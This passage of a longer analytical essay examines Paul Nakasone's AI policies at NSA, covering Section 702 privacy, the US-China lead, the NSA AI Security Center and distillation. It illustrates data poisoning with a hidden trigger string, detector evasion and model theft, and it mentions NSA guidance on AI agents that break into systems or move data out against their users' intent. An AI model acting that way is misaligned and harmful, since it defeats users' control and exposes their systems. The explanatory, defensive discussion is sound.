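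An unclassified summary of the review appeared while Nakasone was in charge. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), the inspectors found that NSA was bringing AI into its operations but needed a better inventory of its AI systems and clearer rules for documenting them. An agency without a complete list of its AI tools would struggle to show that it follows Nakasone's rule that a person makes the decisions in all of them.

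NSA had not finished this work a year after he left. An audit summarized in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) found that the agency's system for governing AI was "still evolving" and that the agency could strengthen its oversight. NSA accepted the audit's recommendations. The public summary omits the names of the AI systems and whether any had caused harm.

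### Section 702 and Americans' privacy

The privacy objection is strongest against applying AI to data collected under Section 702. NSA watches foreigners under that law, but it also picks up the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The ACLU argued that AI could make it easier to search and act on this material.

The ACLU connected Section 702 with AI, but Nakasone did not do so in his 2023 testimony or at CSIS, where he defended Section 702 and discussed AI in separate answers. He came closest in April 2023, when Cory Mills of Florida asked about quantum technology and AI drones. Nakasone replied with a point about encryption, then praised Section 702 for what it revealed about China's activities in South America and Africa.

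He defended Section 702 mostly by pointing to its value and NSA's record of following it. At Billington he said that 59 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2022 contained Section 702 information from NSA. He told CSIS that his staff received training in the rules, that all three branches of government supervised them, and that NSA had a 99 percent rating for complying with the law. April Doss, the agency's general counsel, added that two other people at NSA check each analyst's request to target someone, and that the Justice Department later reviews every request.

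These safeguards are real, but they mostly concern whom NSA targets, and much of the privacy argument is about what analysts search for in the data afterwards. A declassified inspector general's report found that NSA had run searches that broke court-approved procedures, according to *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Later figures, for June to November 2022, showed a 7.7 percent rise in improper searches. That doesn't disprove Nakasone's 99 percent, but a small error rate can still mean many errors if NSA runs many searches.

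AI could help or harm Americans' privacy. Doss said that good intelligence work and privacy both depend on finding the most relevant information. With a model that did this well, analysts would read fewer irrelevant messages from Americans. The same model could also make it practical to examine every message NSA holds, including those nobody would otherwise have had time to read. Outsiders cannot tell how many Americans that would affect, because NSA says it has not found a way to count them without intruding further on their privacy.

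## The American lead in AI and how he proposed to protect it

On 30 March 2023 Matt Gaetz asked Nakasone to concede that China was ahead of the United States in some areas of AI. Nakasone replied that the country needed to focus on using the technology responsibly. Gaetz cut in to ask again who was ahead. "The United States is ahead," Nakasone said, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. Asked what he based this on, he cited "discussions with experts" and added that the country was in "a tenuous place".

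That is weak support for a claim about a whole field, because Nakasone did not name the experts or say what they had compared. The answer could depend on whether they compared the best language models or the number of trained researchers. He also left Gaetz's first question open, since a country can lead overall and still trail in one area, such as face recognition.

Nakasone called the lead tenuous, saying that American entrepreneurs were developing the technology but that nobody should assume this would continue without more investment. He made much the same point at the National Press Club in September 2023, saying the United States was ahead "but this lead should not be taken for granted". The Defense Department's report of the event, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), quotes no figure or comparison to support the claim.

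### The proposed pause

Gaetz had begun with an open letter published about a day earlier. More than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gaetz described the letter as a call not to expand the commercial side of AI, which is a different request, because a company could have stopped training new models and kept selling its old ones.

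Gaetz compared the idea of a pause with the 1990s, when, he said, the United States paused some of its work in space and Russia, China and Iran did not. He asked whether America's adversaries would follow a pause led by American companies. Nakasone said they would keep looking for ways to exploit AI, which suggests he doubted they would pause. But when Gaetz asked whether a pause might hold back American capability, Nakasone said he hadn't thought about that and called it a piece of policy. Gaetz tried once more, and Nakasone went back to talking about developing talent.

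The trade publication MeriTalk reported the following week that Nakasone had "warned about the negative effects of pausing" AI development and had said the American advantage would fray if companies stopped. In the transcript, however, Gaetz gives the warning about a pause. Nakasone did use the word "tenuous," but later, when asked who was ahead. MeriTalk's reading is understandable, and Nakasone may well have opposed a pause, but he declined to say so when asked directly.

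Technology experts warned a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in April 2023 that halting AI development in the United States would give China more power to develop AI on its own terms, according to Fox News.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead depends on how China is making progress. If the United States is a year ahead and China does all its own research, a six-month pause that only Americans observe would halve the lead. If Chinese developers are mostly copying American work, they would soon have less to copy, and the lead would shrink by less than six months.

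The US government has since asked for a much narrower pause. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. VandeHei does not name his sources, so the account needs some caution. If it is right, officials thought that pausing one line of research could help protect the American position, since even unfinished work could be stolen, whereas Gaetz had assumed that a pause could only weaken that position.

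### Whether AI helps the country that is behind

On 27 April 2023, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina suggested that AI might strengthen America's adversaries more than America, because it could make up for other weaknesses in their forces. He said the United States would gain incrementally, while its rivals might gain exponentially.

For example, suppose one army has a thousand good translators and another has ten. If both get software that does the work of five hundred translators, the first army's capacity grows by half and the second's grows about fiftyfold. The first army's advantage in translation falls from a hundred to one to about three to one.

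The argument is weaker where AI needs data to work on. If the first army intercepts a hundred times as many messages, it has far more to translate, so the software may be worth more to it. Minutes earlier, Nakasone had praised the power of going through so much information quickly, which would favour an agency that collects a great deal, but he did not use that point against Jackson. The hacking cases since then give Jackson some support, particularly the case of the two Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to search for unknown software flaws.

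Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, called Jackson's point excellent and said nothing would prevent adversaries from using AI, so American agencies needed the resources to stay ahead. According to the House Armed Services Committee, Nakasone said private companies were driving the technology, so the government needed to partner with them to understand what was happening. He said his agency had also told a number of American companies to secure the intellectual property in their AI, "because this will be a target of our adversaries".

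A month earlier, he had explained why such theft matters when Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the cyber subcommittee, asked him to describe the Chinese threat as he would to Gallagher's grandmother. Nakasone said that a country that steals a secret while a company is still developing it doesn't have to do the research or pay for it, and can reach the market first. This applies strongly to AI, because training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the finished model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy.

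The advice to companies was sensible, but it answered only part of Jackson's argument. Better security can stop a rival from stealing a model, but not from building its own, downloading one that the developer has given away, or paying for access. Jackson had said that the genie was out of the bottle, and he repeated his concern after Nakasone's answer. Moultrie suggested continuing the discussion in the closed session.

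Ronny Jackson of Texas then asked whether American openness gave China more data for its AI. Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed that it gave the Chinese "a certain advantage" in research on the United States. Protecting company secrets would not remove that advantage either.

### The AI Security Center

Nakasone's main practical proposal was the AI Security Center, which he announced at the National Press Club on 28 September 2023. The center followed an NSA study that also produced the agency's AI roadmap. The study found a "clear need" to focus on AI security, according to Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The Associated Press reported that the study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

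Nakasone argued for acting then because the military and its suppliers were putting AI into more and more of their systems, which would give foreign spies more reason to look for weaknesses in it. He thought NSA was well placed to help because it was already responsible for protecting national security systems and worked with defence companies.

He put the new body inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, NSA's unclassified office for working with companies. The other partners he named were national laboratories, universities, the rest of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and selected foreign governments.

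The center's distinctive contribution was to be foreign intelligence. A company can test its own AI for weaknesses, but it usually can't listen to the people planning to attack it. NSA might learn that a foreign group is interested in a certain kind of model and warn the firms that make it. The center would also help write guidelines, methods for evaluating AI systems and frameworks for judging risk. Nakasone said in MeriTalk's *NSA launching new AI security center* that it would "help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property".

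Clark's report for the Defense Department says the center would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems. The tasks Nakasone listed are more modest, since writing guidelines and promoting secure development are mostly advice. The center also brought together work that NSA was already doing. According to Defense One, Nakasone did not say who would lead the center, how large it might grow or when it would be fully running.

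### "Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing"

Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The published accounts of his speech give no examples of these, so the following illustration is not his. It uses a malware detector, a program that examines a file and estimates how likely it is to be malicious.

The detector learns from a large collection of files that people have labelled safe or malicious. An attacker who can tamper with the collection might add some malicious files labelled safe, all containing the same unusual string of characters. The detector may then learn to treat that string as a sign of safety. It will still do well in ordinary tests, because ordinary files don't contain the string, but the attacker can later put the string into a virus to get it past the detector.

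A detector trained on sound data can still miss a virus. An attacker can change the parts the detector relies on without changing the harm the virus causes. If the altered file looks enough like a normal program, the detector will let it through.

An attacker can also submit many slightly different files to the detector and compare the scores to work out which features matter most, which makes the next virus easier to disguise. In some cases, the scores might also reveal that a particular confidential file was in the training data.

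After giving the definition, Nakasone said the country "must also ensure" that foreign actors could not steal American AI capabilities. It makes sense to treat theft as a separate danger, because a spy could copy a detector from the company's server even if the detector had clean training data, caught every virus and leaked no information through its answers. The spy could then test viruses against the copy in private, as often as necessary, and the company might not notice because it would still have its detector.

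The boundary is less clear in practice, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a rough copy of it. Whether that counts as theft or as the model revealing too much became an important question in 2026.

### What the center has done since

The center published its first guidance in April 2024, two months after Nakasone left. According to MeriTalk, it was for defence companies and owners of national security systems deploying AI that others had built. In May 2025 the center and its partners published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems (NSA, 2025). This advice corresponds most closely to the "learning" part of Nakasone's definition.

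NSA continued to publish in this area. In December 2025 it joined American and Australian cybersecurity agencies in issuing advice on putting AI into operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment (NSA, 2025). In March 2026 it warned about weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which includes data, models, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

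Congress gave the center a basis in law in December 2024, so a later director cannot quietly abolish it. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) describes the center's two main roles as developing guidance against tampering with American AI and promoting its secure use in classified systems. The law also covers secure adoption of AI by the defense industrial base, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*.

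A year later, Congress extended the center's work to a problem that Nakasone had treated separately. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. Nakasone had been warning companies about theft since at least April 2023, so it is a little surprising that a specific order for such guidance came more than two and a half years later.

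The center seems to have changed its name in the autumn of 2026. When NSA (2026) announced new encryption measures around the end of September, its website listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center under the collaboration center. By 20 October, it listed a "Super Intelligence Security Center" in the same place. This is probably the same body, since the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

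Under the new name, the center helped write ten practices for handling what NSA (2026) calls control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data out of it. Nakasone's phrase about "doing" the wrong thing is broad enough to include such behaviour, but his 2023 explanation of it was about foreign attackers. The 2026 guidance also covers cases with no attacker.

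The center's future place in NSA is uncertain. In September 2026 the agency began replacing its directorates with five mission centers, one of them for AI. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). Nakasone called the reorganization "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

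The publications show that the center has been active, but not that it has made American AI safer. Better evidence would be defence companies changing their practices because of the guidance, or foreign attackers succeeding less often.

### Distillation and the gap with China

Nakasone's warning that adversaries would go after American AI looks right, although the most prominent dispute is about distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, rather than stealing it through break-ins. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

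Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need to break into a server or have access to the stronger model's internals. The resulting model may be good at the tasks the questions covered and worse at others.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

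Distillation is a problem for Nakasone's advice to secure intellectual property, because securing servers doesn't prevent copying through the product itself. A company can limit how many questions an account may ask and look for suspicious patterns, but it can't stop answering questions without giving up its business. Distillation also fits Jackson's argument rather well, because the company behind gains from the leader's spending.

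The United States still leads in AI in December 2026. Its companies have the strongest public models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and anyone can download many of them. The difference in computing power looks larger. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but it suggests that copying answers is easier than catching up in chips. Epoch AI noted that China had plenty of energy but that Huawei made far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia.

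Nakasone's view of how to keep the lead had broadened by 2025. Asked about DeepSeek, he told The Record that the United States needed an AI strategy covering data, energy, semiconductors and talent. This improved on his short answers in 2023, which had left out computing power. By 2025 he was a director of OpenAI, which stood to gain from government help with energy and chips, but the figures on computing power independently support that part of his argument.

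According to Otto, Nakasone spoke in October 2026 of a "defender's window", a period before adversaries made full use of AI against critical infrastructure and other sensitive targets. Because this window depends on how opponents use AI, the United States could keep the better models and still lose the advantage if its opponents put weaker ones to work faster.

### How far the government and AI companies can cooperate

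Nakasone's plan relied on companies wanting to work with the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can share the government's aims but still reject its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

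A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Nakasone's 2023 remarks on partnership were about sharing information and preventing theft, and had little bearing on who decides how the military may use a company's model.

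Some cooperation continued despite the dispute. VandeHei reports that Anthropic was among the companies that told NSA about the encryption research. He also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. That would be a much stronger role than the one Nakasone described in 2023, when he asked companies to guard their models and offered them intelligence about who might try to steal them.
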